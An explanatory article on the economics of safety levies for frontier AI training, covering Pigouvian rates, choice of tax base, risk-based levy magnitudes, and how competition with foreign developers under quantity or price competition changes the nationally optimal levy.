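# Optimal safety levies on frontier AI training when developers compete across national borders

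## What would a safety levy on AI training charge for?

A safety levy on frontier AI training is a charge that a government would put on developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Its size would depend on the risk that the training imposes on other people. To train a model, a developer runs a learning algorithm over very large amounts of data, on many thousands of specialised chips, for weeks or months. Economists usually measure the effort by compute, the number of arithmetic operations that the chips carry out. The developer pays for the chips, electricity and staff, but not for the chance that the finished model helps somebody make a biological weapon or that people lose control of it. Most of those who would suffer have no contract with the developer and no say in whether it trains the model.

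In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), the English economist Arthur Pigou argued that a state can correct harms of this kind by taxing the activity that causes them. Applying this to AI is more complicated because developers compete across national borders. If a government charges its own developers for the whole harm, they may lose business to foreign competitors, so the government may prefer a different rate.

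### External harm and the Pigouvian rate

External harm is the expected loss that one more unit of training imposes on people other than the developer. The expected loss is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $5 billion loss counts as $5 million, whether or not the loss occurs. A levy equal to the external harm is called the Pigouvian rate. The national Pigouvian rate includes only harm at home, while the global rate also includes harm to people in other countries.

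A small example shows why only this rate works. Suppose a developer buys compute in blocks that cost 40 million dollars each. The first block adds 95 million dollars to its revenue, and each further block adds 10 million less than the one before. Each block also imposes an expected loss of 20 million dollars on other people. With no levy, the developer buys six blocks, because the sixth adds 45 million dollars in revenue and a seventh would add only 35 million. But the full cost of a block, including the expected loss to others, is 60 million dollars. The fifth and sixth blocks add only 55 million and 45 million, so together they leave the country 20 million dollars worse off.

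With a levy of 20 million dollars per block, the developer faces the true cost of 60 million per block and stops at four, which is the right number. A levy of 10 million would let through a fifth block that does more harm than good, and a levy of 30 million would stop the fourth, which was worth 5 million dollars more than its true cost.

Let *R(q)* be the developer's revenue from *q* units of training, *c* the cost of a unit, *H(q)* the total harm to others and *t* the levy. The developer expands until *R′(q) = c + t*, while the country does best where *R′(q) = c + H′(q)*. The developer therefore chooses the best quantity for the country when *t* equals *H′(q)* at that quantity. This means the levy has to match the harm from the last unit, which may be far from the average harm per unit. The regulator needs an estimate of that harm but does not need to know what the training is worth to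 the developer, which is the main advantage of a charge over a cap.

This simplified example treats the developer's revenue as the whole benefit of the training and assumes there is no foreign rival to whom a levy might shift profit. The 80 million dollars the developer pays is not a loss to the country, since the government can spend it or return it.

### What to measure

A government must choose something to measure before it can charge developers for risk, and this choice of base determines what a developer can do to pay less.

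Training compute is the obvious thing to charge for. A regulator can check it against chips and electricity use, and can estimate roughly how much a run will need before it starts. If a run of 10²⁷ operations caused 3.4 billion dollars of external harm, a levy of 3.40 dollars per 10¹⁸ operations would match that harm. But compute is only a proxy for harm. A developer that made its run half as dangerous with the same amount of compute would still pay the full levy, while one that reached the same dangerous capability with half the compute would pay half.

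A subtler problem is that safety work uses compute too. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who race to build a system and split their compute between performance and safety. (The paper uses "safety tax" in a different sense, for the extra cost of making a system safe.) Performance is *p = B·Xₚ^β*, where *Xₚ* is the compute used for performance. Safety, the probability that a developer does not cause a disaster, is *s = A·Xₛ^α·p^(−θ)*, so it rises with the compute used for safety, *Xₛ*, and falls as performance improves. In the numerical solution for the equilibrium between two identical developers, more expensive compute made a disaster less likely only when *θ* was greater than *α/β*.

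The reason is clear when a developer scales up compute for safety and performance together. With *α* and *β* both at 0.5, the threshold for *θ* is 1. At *θ* = 1.5, quadrupling both kinds of compute cuts the odds of a safe outcome by about 30 percent, so a levy that discourages compute helps. At *θ* = 0.5, the same expansion raises those odds by about 40 percent, so the levy does harm. As the paper notes, far less research exists on how safety scales with compute than on how performance does, so nobody can say with confidence whether *θ* is above or below the threshold for frontier training. Exempting safety work from the levy would avoid the problem in principle, but an auditor would have to separate the two uses of compute, and the same stretch of training often serves both.

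A levy on the final run alone also gives developers a reason to move work into experiments, smaller trial models or later rounds of training. Adding research compute to the base removes that incentive, but the levy then also falls on many small experiments that endanger nobody, along with much of the safety research.

A levy based on assessed risk fits the definition exactly. A regulator or an accredited assessor estimates how much a planned run adds to the probability of serious harm, and the developer pays that added probability times the loss. Only this base directly rewards a developer for making a run safer. However, the scheme then depends entirely on an estimate that is very hard to make and that the developer has a strong reason to dispute. A workable compromise might be to charge for compute at a rate that depends on the run's assessed risk class.

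A levy could charge for tokens, the fragments of text by which developers meter and bill the use of a model. Tokens are simple to count, but they measure sales, so a developer that trained a dangerous model and kept it for internal use would pay nothing, even if someone later stole the model.

### Why a revenue tax is a different thing

Most of the debate on taxing AI concerns money and jobs. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) ask how governments could raise revenue if machines did most of the work and wages shrank as a tax base. They expressly leave aside taxes meant to correct external harms, including existential risk. They treat a token tax as a tax on consumption, suitable while human labour is losing its value, provided it falls only on final users. They treat a compute tax as a tax on capital. Because it discourages investment, they reserve it mainly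 for a later stage in which autonomous AI systems absorb much of the economy's output. Even at that stage, they recommend exempting AI development, the activity that a safety levy would charge.

The designer of a revenue tax counts every training run it prevents as a loss. Korinek and Lockwood therefore favour taxing rent (profit above the normal return), because such a tax leaves behaviour unchanged. A safety levy is meant to change behaviour, so one that didn't would have failed unless training was already at the right level. Taxes meant to slow job losses also aim to change behaviour, but they are based on how many workers a model displaces, not on how dangerous it is. A model that can design a pathogen may displace hardly any workers, so such a tax could leave it almost untaxed while charging for a call-centre model that endangers no one's life.

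One charge can serve several purposes. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) gives three reasons to tax AI: to correct harmful activity, to redistribute its costs and gains, and to pay for oversight. The revenue from a safety levy could go to inspectors or displaced workers, but the need for revenue has no bearing on the rate.

### How large might it be?

US agencies value a life at around 10 million dollars when they write safety rules, based on what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk. At that value, a one-in-a-million chance of death amounts to 10 dollars a person. The United States has about 340 million people, so a training run that adds a one-in-a-million chance of killing every American imposes an external harm of about 3.4 billion dollars on the country.

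Developers seldom disclose what a single run costs, so 1 billion and 10 billion dollars serve below as round figures for comparison.

| Added chance of killing all Americans | National external harm | Share of a $1 billion run | Share of a $10 billion run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | $34 million | 3% | 0.3% |
| 1 in 10 million | $340 million | 34% | 3% |
| 1 in 1 million | $3.4 billion | 340% | 34% |
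| 1 in 100,000 | $34 billion | 3,400% | 340% |

At a risk of one in a million, the levy is more than three times the cost of a 1 billion dollar training run. The two are equal at a risk of about one in 3.4 million, which is too small for any existing test to confirm or exclude. Disagreement about the probability changes the levy by factors of a thousand, far more than disagreement about the value of a life, which might change it by a factor of two or three.

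Many researchers would put the risk much higher than one in a million. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. If a 5 percent risk were spread evenly over a thousand frontier runs, the levy on each would be 170 billion dollars. The even spread is arbitrary, and some of that risk comes from how people use models after training, but a levy anywhere near that size would in effect ban frontier training.

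Jones, an economist at Stanford, approaches the question from the other end. Taking it as given that AI will arrive, how much should a country spend each year on making it less likely to kill everyone? In the model a representative person divides income between consumption and safety spending, and the catastrophe either happens or does not happen at the end of a period of about ten years. If *s* is the share of income that goes to safety, the best choice satisfies

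*s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V*

where *η* is the percentage fall in risk from one percent more spending, *δ* is the risk that remains, and *V* is the value of a person's remaining life measured in years of consumption. The usual 10 million dollars, divided by annual consumption of 56,000 dollars a head, makes *V* about 180. With an *η* of only 0.01 and a risk of 1 percent, the right-hand side is 1.8 percent, so spending of nearly 2 percent of GDP would already be worthwhile.

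The full calculation gives larger numbers. Jones starts from a 1 percent risk, half of which spending could remove, and supposes that spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade. Changing one assumption at a time gives results from 5.9 percent, if only a fifth of the risk is removable, to 29.5 percent, if future generations are given some weight. Across 10 million simulations with randomly drawn assumptions, the average was 8.1 percent. The best amount was zero in a third of them, typically because the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it.

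Estimates of the value of life are well grounded for tiny risks. Applied to a 1 percent risk, they imply that each American would give up 100,000 dollars to avoid it, more than a year's GDP per head, and people's behaviour towards small risks is weak evidence for that. The figures for how well safety spending works are guesses, but a levy does not depend on them. A Pigouvian charge is based on how much a training run adds to the risk, and a developer could lower the risk by training less even if safety research achieved nothing. In some of the cases where Jones finds that a country should spend nothing on safety research, it should still charge for training.

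Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask whether to build transformative AI at all. Even assuming, optimistically, that it would raise economic growth to 30 percent a year, the planner in their baseline case would build it only if the one-off risk of extinction were below 0.28 percent. They put actual spending on AI safety at close to zero percent of GDP.

### Disagreement about the risk

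*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) makes the most developed economic case against such a levy. In its model, a developer can release a product to everybody at once or try it first on a limited group of users, and the harm to others grows with the number of users. Developers are more optimistic about the harm than the rest of society, and the regulator cannot see how optimistic each one is.

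A tax on harm after it has happened would work perfectly if everyone shared the same beliefs, but an optimistic developer expects a small bill and releases too much. A tax on expected harm, paid in advance, avoids this because the regulator uses its own estimate. But to reach the ideal outcome, it also needs two corrections that depend on the developer's private beliefs, and a developer asked about those beliefs would pretend to be pessimistic to lower its tax. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that mandatory trials followed by a decision to approve or withdraw do better than any tax at a flat rate per licence sold.

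The argument is strong against billing developers after the event. Limited liability is a further problem with such billing, since a developer cannot pay more than it has, and after an extinction there would be no one to collect. The argument is much weaker against a charge in advance. One of its two corrections concerns only the harm that the developer expects to suffer itself, which is a small part of the total when the potential victims are a whole population. The other concerns the value of what a trial would reveal, which matters a great deal for a product that a regulator can withdraw but much less for a run whose harm would be irreversible. Where release is irreversible, the argument's own best policy reduces to comparing expected benefit with expected harm, which is the comparison a developer faces under a Pigouvian rate.

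The result applies only to taxes at a constant rate per licence. Guerreiro and colleagues show in an appendix that a tax schedule with jumps, which confiscates the revenue of a developer that departs from the efficient choice, does as well as their approval scheme. They also contrast their finding with Joshua Gans's *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2025), in which unrestricted taxes in advance reach the ideal outcome, but Gans's model has no hidden disagreement over risk. The objection is still a good reason to require testing alongside a levy, because a regulator that learns nothing about the risk will keep charging the wrong rate.

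### Runs that are not alike

The other difficulty is that most of the danger may come from the first training run to pass the existing frontier, because that run creates a capability nobody has had before. A fifth developer that reaches the same level may add little further danger.

Suppose the first run adds a one-in-a-million chance of killing all Americans and each of four followers adds one in 20 million. The external harm is 3.4 billion dollars for the leader and 170 million for each follower. A uniform charge that raised the same total would be 816 million dollars a run. The leader would pay about a quarter of the harm it causes, and each follower would pay almost five times the harm it causes. The charge might therefore stop the four safer runs while the dangerous one went ahead.

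This is a sound objection to a flat rate, but Pigou's principle doesn't require one. The levy should equal the harm caused by each particular unit, so the rate can rise steeply once a run exceeds the largest that anyone has completed. With a steep schedule, however, developers will keep their runs just below the size at which the rate jumps, and those with more efficient methods may pass the frontier in capability while staying under it in compute. It is also not certain that the followers are harmless. In one version of the model by Jensen and colleagues, only the winner of the race can cause a disaster, but in their base version every developer has a separate chance of causing one. If the base version is closer to the truth, each additional developer adds to the danger, and a flatter rate is not far wrong.

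### What governments have proposed and enacted

Sebastian Mallaby, a writer at the Council on Foreign Relations, has proposed a "risk tax" on AI, which is the closest proposal to a safety levy, at least in name. Mallaby's *The AI Trilemma* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) starts from the premise that American policymakers want to stay ahead of China, calm an anxious public and keep innovation alive, and that these aims conflict.

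The proposals before American legislators in 2026 have other targets. Faivre and Cen describe Senator Bernie Sanders's bill for a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in stock, to start a public wealth fund. Senator Mark Kelly has proposed that technology companies contribute to a fund for workers, infrastructure and the environment, and Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for an AI tax with data centres' energy use in mind. Virginia's lawmakers have approved what seems to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use.

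*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) is the fullest catalogue of proposed and possible local, state and federal AI taxes in the United States. None of the 34 is a charge on training runs or on the risk they carry. The closest are taxes on computer equipment, chip tariffs or export fees, and taxes on cloud computing and tokens. A developer would pay the same chip tax whether it used the hardware to forecast the weather or to train a frontier model.

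No government appears to have enacted a levy based on training risk by December 2026, though the evidence is firmer for the United States than for other countries. Guerreiro and colleagues describe the European Union's AI Act as relying on bans and on testing before full deployment. The United States relies on liability after harm has occurred. A levy would have a procedural advantage there because, as Faivre and Cen point out, Congress can pass tax legislation by a simple majority through budget reconciliation, while most other regulation needs enough Senate votes to overcome a filibuster.

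## Does a foreign rival justify a levy below the Pigouvian rate?

A levy that makes the home developer train less may shift some of its sales, and the profit on them, to a foreign rival. Under some conditions, that lost profit justifies a rate below the external harm. The reasoning comes from 1980s trade economics on whether governments should subsidise their exporters.

### Subsidising an exporter

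In a fully competitive industry, the benefit of an export subsidy goes to foreign customers through lower prices, and firms still earn only a normal return. James Brander and Barbara Spencer, in *Export Subsidies and International Market Share Rivalry* (1985), studied industries with so few producers that each earns a rent, or profit above the normal return. In these industries, a government can try to move some of the rent from foreign firms to domestic ones, which economists call rent shifting.

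*Strategic trade policy* (Spencer and Brander, 2008) illustrates the idea with Boeing and Airbus. Suppose either company could build a new aircraft and sell it only to a third country. A company that entered alone would earn 50, but if both entered, each would lose 5. Europe commits to pay Airbus 6 if it enters. Airbus then gains from entering whatever Boeing does, so Boeing stays out. Airbus earns 56, European taxpayers pay 6, and Europe is 50 better off than if Boeing had entered alone.

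Most rivals compete for market share rather than survival. Brander and Spencer modeled that case as quantity competition, using a model Antoine-Augustin Cournot published in 1838. Each firm chooses how much to produce, and the price adjusts until buyers take the combined output. A firm's best response is the quantity that earns it the most, given what its rival produces. If one firm produces more, the price falls and the other does best to produce less. The market reaches equilibrium when each firm's quantity is the best response to the other's.

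The same model fits two AI developers, one at home and one abroad, that sell only to customers in a third country. Suppose each unit of training supports one unit of sales and both developers have a unit cost of *c*. The price, in millions of dollars, is *A − q₁ − q₂*, where *q₁* is the home developer's quantity and *q₂* is the foreign developer's. Let *A − c* be 12. The home developer's best response is *q₁ = (12 − q₂)/2*, and the foreign developer's is *q₂ = (12 − q₁)/2*. In equilibrium, each supplies 4 units at a price 4 million dollars above unit cost and earns a profit of 16 million dollars.

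If the home developer could commit to supplying 6 units, the foreign developer's best response would be 3, and the home developer would earn 18 million dollars instead of 16 million. But the foreign developer has no reason to believe such a promise, because against 3 foreign units the home developer would rather supply 4.5. A subsidy of 3 million dollars a unit makes the promise credible, because supplying 6 units becomes the home developer's best response. Its profit rises from 16 million to 36 million and taxpayers pay 18 million, so the country gains 2 million. The foreign developer's profit falls from 16 million to 9 million.

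A foreign government can also subsidise. If both governments do, the best subsidy for each is 2.4 million a unit, and each country ends up with 11.5 million instead of the 16 million it would get if neither subsidised. Spencer and Brander describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, because each country gains by subsidising alone but both lose when both subsidise. They see this as the reason governments sign trade agreements that restrict export subsidies.

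### From subsidies to weak pollution rules

A government that has agreed not to subsidise exports can still help its exporters by regulating their pollution less strictly. Conrad (1993), in *Taxes and subsidies for pollution-intensive industries as trade policy*, found that a country could capture more of the world market by subsidising pollution abatement or a heavily taxed polluting input. Barrett (1994), in *Strategic Environmental Policy and International Trade*, showed that a government may gain from setting weak standards, under which the last unit of clean-up costs a firm less than the damage it prevents. Barrett's result holds when firms compete on quantity but reverses when they compete on price.

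In *Equilibrium Pollution Taxes in Open Economies with Imperfect Competition*, Kennedy (1994) models two governments that compete in setting pollution taxes, and separates two effects on those taxes. Rent capture lowers them because each government wants its own firms to win sales, while pollution shifting raises them because each would rather have the dirty production take place in the other country.

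In 1994, Michael Rauscher compared the treatment of exporters with that of firms that sell only at home. *Optimal environmental policy differentials in open economies under emissions constraints* (Withagen, Florax and Mulatu, 2007) summarises this work as finding that a country harms itself by regulating its exporters more leniently if world markets are perfectly competitive and pollution stays within borders. A lower levy can benefit the country only where there are rents to shift from foreign firms to domestic ones. If frontier developers compete so hard that they earn no more than a normal return, a foreign rival gives the government no reason to lower the levy.

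### The best levy with one foreign rival

To apply the argument to a safety levy, we assume that each unit of home training causes harm *d* and is charged a levy *t*. People at home bear all of this harm, and the foreign developer pays no levy. The home government sets *t* before either developer chooses its quantity.

The home developer earns *(A − c − t − q₁ − q₂) × q₁*. An extra unit brings in the margin on that unit but lowers the price of all the others, so the developer stops expanding where

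*A − c − t − 2q₁ − q₂ = 0*.

The foreign developer's best response is still *q₂ = (A − c − q₁)/2*, so it supplies half a unit less for every extra unit from the home developer. Solving the two conditions together gives

*q₁ = (A − c − 2t)/3* and *q₂ = (A − c + t)/3*.

Since the levy is only a transfer to the government, the country's gain is the developer's profit before the levy, minus the harm: *(A − c − d − q₁ − q₂) × q₁*. The government can work out what the developer must take as given, namely that an extra home unit will displace half a foreign unit. This displacement holds the price up by half a million dollars on each of the *q₁* units that the home developer sells. The country does best where

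*A − c − d − 2q₁ − q₂ + q₁/2 = 0*.

Subtracting this from the developer's condition leaves

*t = d − q₁/2*.

The nationally optimal levy equals the harm minus half the quantity sold abroad. Substituting for *q₁* turns this into *t = (6d − (A − c))/4*, which gives the following results when *A − c* is 12.

| Harm per unit ($ million) | Home units sold | Discount ($ million) | Best levy ($ million) | Levy as share of harm |
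|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.5 | −1.5 (a subsidy) | below zero |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 75% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 90% |

At a harm of 3 million dollars a unit, the home government charges half the Pigouvian rate. At 2 million it charges nothing, and at 1 million it pays the developer to train more. The discount depends on the developer's sales abroad, so it is not a fixed percentage of the harm. As the harm grows, the developer sells less abroad under the best policy, so there is less rent to protect and the levy approaches the full rate. It reaches the full rate at a harm of 6 million, where the home developer sells nothing.

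In this model the developer's profit per unit after the levy equals *q₁*, so the discount is half of that profit. As a rough illustration, suppose a training run adds a one-in-a-million chance of killing every American, an external harm of 3.4 billion dollars. If the developer expects 1 billion dollars in profit on foreign sales after paying the levy, the discount is about 500 million dollars, or 15 percent of the harm. If the risk were ten times as large and the expected profit the same, the discount would be 1.5 percent. A government that believes the larger estimates of AI risk therefore has little to gain from arguing over the discount.

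Even at moderate levels of harm, the country loses little by charging the full Pigouvian rate instead of a discounted one. If each unit does 3 million dollars of harm, the best levy brings the country a net gain of 4.5 million dollars and the full rate brings 4 million. Having no levy also brings 4 million, but this is a coincidence. At 4 million of harm a unit, the full rate brings about 1.8 million of a possible 2 million, while having no levy brings no net gain. At 5 million, the country would lose 4 million without a levy. With straight-line demand and equal costs, the full rate always achieves eight ninths of the largest possible gain, as long as the home developer sells anything.

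### When both governments set a levy

Suppose the foreign government faces the same harm of 3 million dollars per unit from its own developer and also sets its levy strategically. The rule *t = d − q/2* then holds for each country. With equal levies, each developer supplies *(12 − t)/3* units, so both governments charge 1.2 million dollars, less than the 1.5 million that one would charge if the other had no levy.

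In this model, the home government's best levy falls as the foreign levy rises, because a foreign levy shifts sales to the home developer, and more sales mean a larger discount from the Pigouvian rate. If the foreign government charged the full 3 million, the home government's best levy would be only 0.75 million. The home country would then gain 10.1 million dollars and the foreign country 5.1 million. If both charged the full rate, each would gain 9 million, but with both at 1.2 million, each gains only about 6.5 million. Governments undercutting each other's levies therefore face the same prisoner's dilemma as governments outbidding each other's subsidies.

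### Market power without a foreign rival

An older reason for taxing a polluter less than the harm it causes is market power, which applies even within one country. James Buchanan pointed out in 1969 that a monopolist already produces too little, because it holds output down to keep the price up, and that a pollution tax makes it produce even less. A. H. Barnett expressed this argument as a formula in 1980. *Optimal Pollution Taxation in a Cournot Duopoly* (Simpson 1995) explains that the best tax falls further below the harm as the gap between price and marginal cost widens, and as output responds more strongly to a change in emissions.

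Suppose one developer serves the home market alone, with a price of *A − q*, the same 12 million for *A − c*, and a harm of 3 million a unit. With no levy it supplies 6 units. But buyers value every unit up to the ninth at more than its full cost, including the harm, so the country would be better off with 9. A levy of 3 million a unit would cut supply to 4.5 units and leave the country worse off. The monopolist's 6 units are the best quantity for the country when the harm is 6 million a unit, so the government should charge a levy only if the harm is greater than that.

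Peter Asch and Joseph Seneca compared charging a monopolist for the full harm with charging it nothing. According to *Effluent taxation in monopoly markets*, which extends their analysis, which policy is better depends on how large the harm is relative to the monopolist's margin of price over cost. In the example, the margin without a levy is 6 million, and the full charge is better than no charge only if the harm exceeds 8 million.

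A government has both reasons to discount the levy when its developer has customers at home and a rival abroad. Straume (2003), in *Economic integration and environmental policy coordination*, models two countries whose firms sell in both markets. Each government has reason to lower its tax to increase output for home buyers and capture more of the rent, and reason to raise it to reduce pollution for residents.

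The two-developer model shows how much home customers can matter. Let a share *s* of all buyers live in the home country. An extra home unit displaces half a foreign unit, so total supply rises by half a unit and every buyer pays half a million dollars less per unit. The best levy becomes

*t = d − q₁/2 − s(q₁ + q₂)/2*.

If the harm is 3 million and none of the buyers live in the home country, the levy is 1.5 million. If a quarter of the buyers live there, the levy falls to zero.

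Foreign competition explains only part of that cut. The last term reflects the high price that home buyers pay because so few developers serve them. More competition at home would reduce that part of the cut, even if the foreign developer stayed as strong. The argument also assumes that the harm per unit is constant and that the benefit of cheaper AI services can outweigh it. Neary (2006), in *International Trade and the Environment*, surveys models of this kind and doubts that they can deal with small probabilities of catastrophe.

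### Can the government commit?

The foreign developer supplies less only because it expects the home developer to supply more. The government must therefore fix the levy before the developers choose their quantities, and both developers must believe that it will stay fixed. Neary calls this the key assumption behind the result. The government's only advantage over the developers is that it can commit to its choice in advance. It has no better information about the market than they do.

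Suppose the government announces a levy of 1.5 million dollars a unit and the foreign developer responds by building capacity for 4.5 units. Once that capacity is in place, the discount can no longer affect it, so the government would do better to raise the levy to the full 3 million. The home developer would cut its supply from 3 units to 2.25, and the country's gain would rise from 4.5 million to about 5.1 million.

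A foreign developer that expects this will ignore the announcement and plan for a levy of 3 million. It will supply 5 units, the home developer will supply 2, and the home government will charge the full Pigouvian rate after all. Withagen and colleagues prove a related result for a country with a fixed emissions limit. If policymakers take foreign supply as given, exporters should pay the same emissions tax as everyone else.

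It is doubtful that a government could commit to a discounted safety levy. A tax written into law is hard to change quickly, and one in force before developers order chips and build data centres might influence those decisions. But the rate has to follow the estimated risk, and a regulator will revise that estimate whenever tests reveal a new danger or a better safeguard. Each revision is a chance to abandon the discount. A formula that fixed the discount in law and let only the harm estimate vary would be more credible, though the regulator could still undo the discount by raising its estimate.

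The order of decisions matters in another way, because training resembles research and development (R&D) more than routine production. A developer pays for a training run before it knows what it will sell. In *International R & D Rivalry and Industrial Strategy* (1983), Spencer and Brander modelled firms that invest in R&D and then compete on quantity, and found that a government could shift rent by subsidising the R&D.

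Firms competing with a foreign rival already have a reason to overinvest, since a large investment persuades the rival to hold back. Ulph (1994), in *Strategic Environmental Policy and International Trade*, found that governments distort their environmental policy less when producers also behave strategically. If developers already train more than their sales warrant to discourage foreign competitors, the simple model's discount from the Pigouvian rate is probably too large.

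### What the government has to know

The rule of half the quantity sold depends on straight-line demand, equal costs and identical products. More generally, the discount is the product of three numbers: how much the home developer sells abroad, how far the price falls when supply rises by one unit, and how much foreign supply falls when home supply rises by one unit. A regulator could read the first from the developer's accounts, but would have to estimate the other two for a policy nobody has tried, in a market where products and prices change every few months.

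Small changes in these assumptions have large effects on the best levy. Straume notes that rent is harder to capture when products differ, because customers switch less readily. Suppose an extra unit of one developer's service lowers its rival's price by half as much as its own. At a harm of 3 million dollars a unit, the best levy rises from 1.5 million dollars to about 2.6 million, or 86 percent of the harm. If customers come to rely on one developer's model for particular work, the discount from the Pigouvian rate may be small even though the developers look like close rivals.

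It is uncertain even whether a foreign rival justifies a lower levy or a higher one. Spencer and Brander acknowledge that a government needs detailed knowledge of an industry to tell whether to subsidise or tax its exports, and that having more domestic than foreign firms can change the answer. *Revisiting Strategic Protectionism in Network Markets* (2026) cites work showing that network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people use it, can also reverse the best trade policy. Developers whose models become a platform for other companies' software may well benefit from such effects.

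Simpson found another exception, in which the best pollution tax exceeds the harm because a higher tax moves production from a less efficient firm to a more efficient one. Since theory can support a tax above or below the harm, and there is almost no way to establish which case applies to a given industry, Simpson suggested that the Pigouvian rate may be the best rule in practice. The argument for this rule is stronger for AI because the home developer knows its costs and customers far better than the regulator does. The developer also gains from every dollar of discount, so it has good reason to exaggerate the sales at stake and the strength of its foreign rival.

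### Who receives the profit

The discount also rests on the assumption that all the home developer's profit goes to people at home. Large AI developers raise money from investors around the world, and profit that goes to a foreign shareholder benefits the home country no more than profit that goes to a foreign developer. If foreigners own a quarter of the home developer's shares, the best levy in the two-developer model is the full Pigouvian rate. If they own more than a quarter, the best levy is higher than that, because it then collects money from people abroad. Corporate tax on the profit and unusually high wages for local staff would keep part of the rent at home and restore some of the discount.

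A lower levy also forces the government to raise more money from other taxes, which discourage work and investment. Spencer and Brander observe that this weakens the case for subsidies and strengthens the case for policies that raise money. If each dollar of levy revenue saves the country an extra 20 cents by replacing other taxes, the best levy at a harm of 3 million rises from 1.5 million to about 2.1 million, which is still below the Pigouvian rate of 3 million.

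### Better ways to shift rent

Barrett finds that weak environmental rules improve competitiveness less efficiently than an export or R&D subsidy does, and did not recommend them as trade policy. Neary shows that a government able to set the best export subsidy should charge polluters for the full damage, even when it is trying to shift rent. In the models of Barrett, Conrad and Kennedy, the discount on the tax only makes up for a subsidy that the government cannot pay.

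In the two-developer model, charging 3 million dollars a unit and returning 1.5 million as an export subsidy has the same effect as charging 1.5 million, because the developer can reduce harm only by training less. The policies differ if the developer can also make each unit safer. Suppose that removing *x* million dollars of harm from a unit costs *x²/2* million. If the developer has to pay for all the harm, it removes 1 million of the 3 million at a cost of half a million. If it pays for only half the harm, it removes half a million, even though further safety work would be worth more to the country than it costs.

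In this version, the best levy without a subsidy charges for about two thirds of the harm, up from half, and the country gains 5.7 million dollars. If the country instead charges for all the harm and pays the best export subsidy, it gains 6.1 million. Both policies help the developer sell abroad, but a discount on the levy also weakens its incentive to make training safer.

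## When should the levy be at or above the Pigouvian rate?

The case for a discount from the Pigouvian rate rests on the assumption that each country has one developer and that both developers choose quantities. If they compete on price instead, or if the home country has several developers, the home country's best levy may equal or exceed the Pigouvian rate. The harm still falls entirely on the home country and, unless stated otherwise, all customers live in a third country.

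### Developers that compete on price

In price (Bertrand) competition, each developer sets a price and customers decide how much to buy. Eaton and Grossman (1986), in *Optimal trade and industrial policy under oligopoly*, found that a country with one exporting firm should often subsidise it when firms compete by choosing quantities (Cournot competition), but generally tax it when they compete on price.

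When the home developer raises its price, some of its customers move to the foreign developer, which can then raise its own price, sending some of them back. So the home developer would gain if its rival expected it to charge a high price. But it can't credibly promise to do so, because it would do better to undercut a rival that believed the promise. A levy raises the home developer's cost per unit, which makes the high price worth charging. Brander (1995), in the survey *Strategic Trade Policy*, describes the tax as making a promise credible, whereas a subsidy under quantity competition makes a threat credible.

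To find the best levy, let the home developer sell *q₁ = k − p₁ + b·p₂* units, where *p₁* is its own price, *p₂* is the foreign price and *b* lies between 0 and 1. The foreign developer's demand has the same form. A higher *b* means that more customers switch when prices change. The home developer earns *(p₁ − c − t) × q₁*. Raising its price by 1 million dollars brings in *q₁* million more on existing sales but loses one sale, so it stops where

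*p₁ − c − t = q₁*.

The foreign developer's best response is *p₂ = (k + c + b·p₁)/2*. It raises its price by *b/2* for each increase of 1 at home, which returns *b²/2* of a sale to the home developer. The government can count on this response, so it treats the price increase as losing only *1 − b²/2* sales. The country does best where

*(p₁ − c − d) × (1 − b²/2) = q₁*.

Combining the two conditions gives

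*t = d + q₁ × b²/(2 − b²)*.

The best levy is the harm plus a surcharge. Since *q₁* is also the developer's profit per unit after the levy, the surcharge is a fraction of that profit: 3 percent when *b* is 0.25, 14 percent when it is 0.5 and 39 percent when it is 0.75. In *Export Taxes under Bertrand Duopoly*, Clarke and Collie (2006) derive an equivalent formula for an export tax when production does no harm, and show that this tax is smaller than the best subsidy for the same products under quantity competition.

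Suppose *b* is 0.5, the harm is $3 million a unit, and each developer would sell 10.5 units if both priced at unit cost. With a levy of $3 million a unit, the home developer charges $8.6 million above unit cost and the foreign developer $7.4 million. The best levy is $3.75 million, which raises these margins to $9 million and $7.5 million. Without the $0.75 million surcharge, the home developer would not keep its margin at $9 million, because it would prefer about $8.6 million when the foreign margin is $7.5 million.

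The surcharge raises the home country's net gain (profit plus levy revenue, minus the harm) only slightly, from 31.4 million to 31.5 million. It raises the foreign developer's profit by about ten times as much, from 54.8 million to 56.3 million, and customers pay for both increases.

If the foreign government faces the same harm and reasons the same way, each government sets a levy of about 3.8 million. Each country then gains 37.5 million, compared with 36 million if both set the levy equal to the harm. So governments acting alone don't undercut each other as they do under quantity competition, although the exporting countries would gain still more by agreeing on a higher levy.

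The surcharge depends heavily on where customers live. When some of them live in the country that sets the levy, its own residents pay part of the higher price. In this example, the surcharge disappears once about 9 percent of customers are domestic, and above that share the best levy is below the harm.

The case for a tax also depends on the government moving first. Brander cites testimony from a former chairman of the US Export-Import Bank that exporters such as Boeing credibly set their prices before the bank decided how much to subsidise foreign buyers. In models with this order, the exporter sets a high price because it expects the government to offset that price, and the best policy switches from a tax back to a subsidy. A regulator that revises the levy after developers have set their prices could face the same pressure to cut it.

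The levy should also equal the harm when the home developer correctly predicts its rival's response and acts on that prediction. In Eaton and Grossman's work, the strategic reason to intervene is the gap between how foreign firms respond and how the home firm expects them to. Without that gap, the home developer already competes as the government would want, so the levy only has to charge for the harm.

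### Several developers at home

A country with several developers has another reason not to discount the levy, because its developers compete with each other as well as with foreign ones. Dixit (1984), in *International Trade Policy for Oligopolistic Industries*, extended the theory to any number of firms on each side. As Brander explains, when a country subsidizes all its firms, each firm's domestic rivals expand, which lowers that firm's profit. With enough home firms and few foreign ones, the country should tax exports even under quantity competition.

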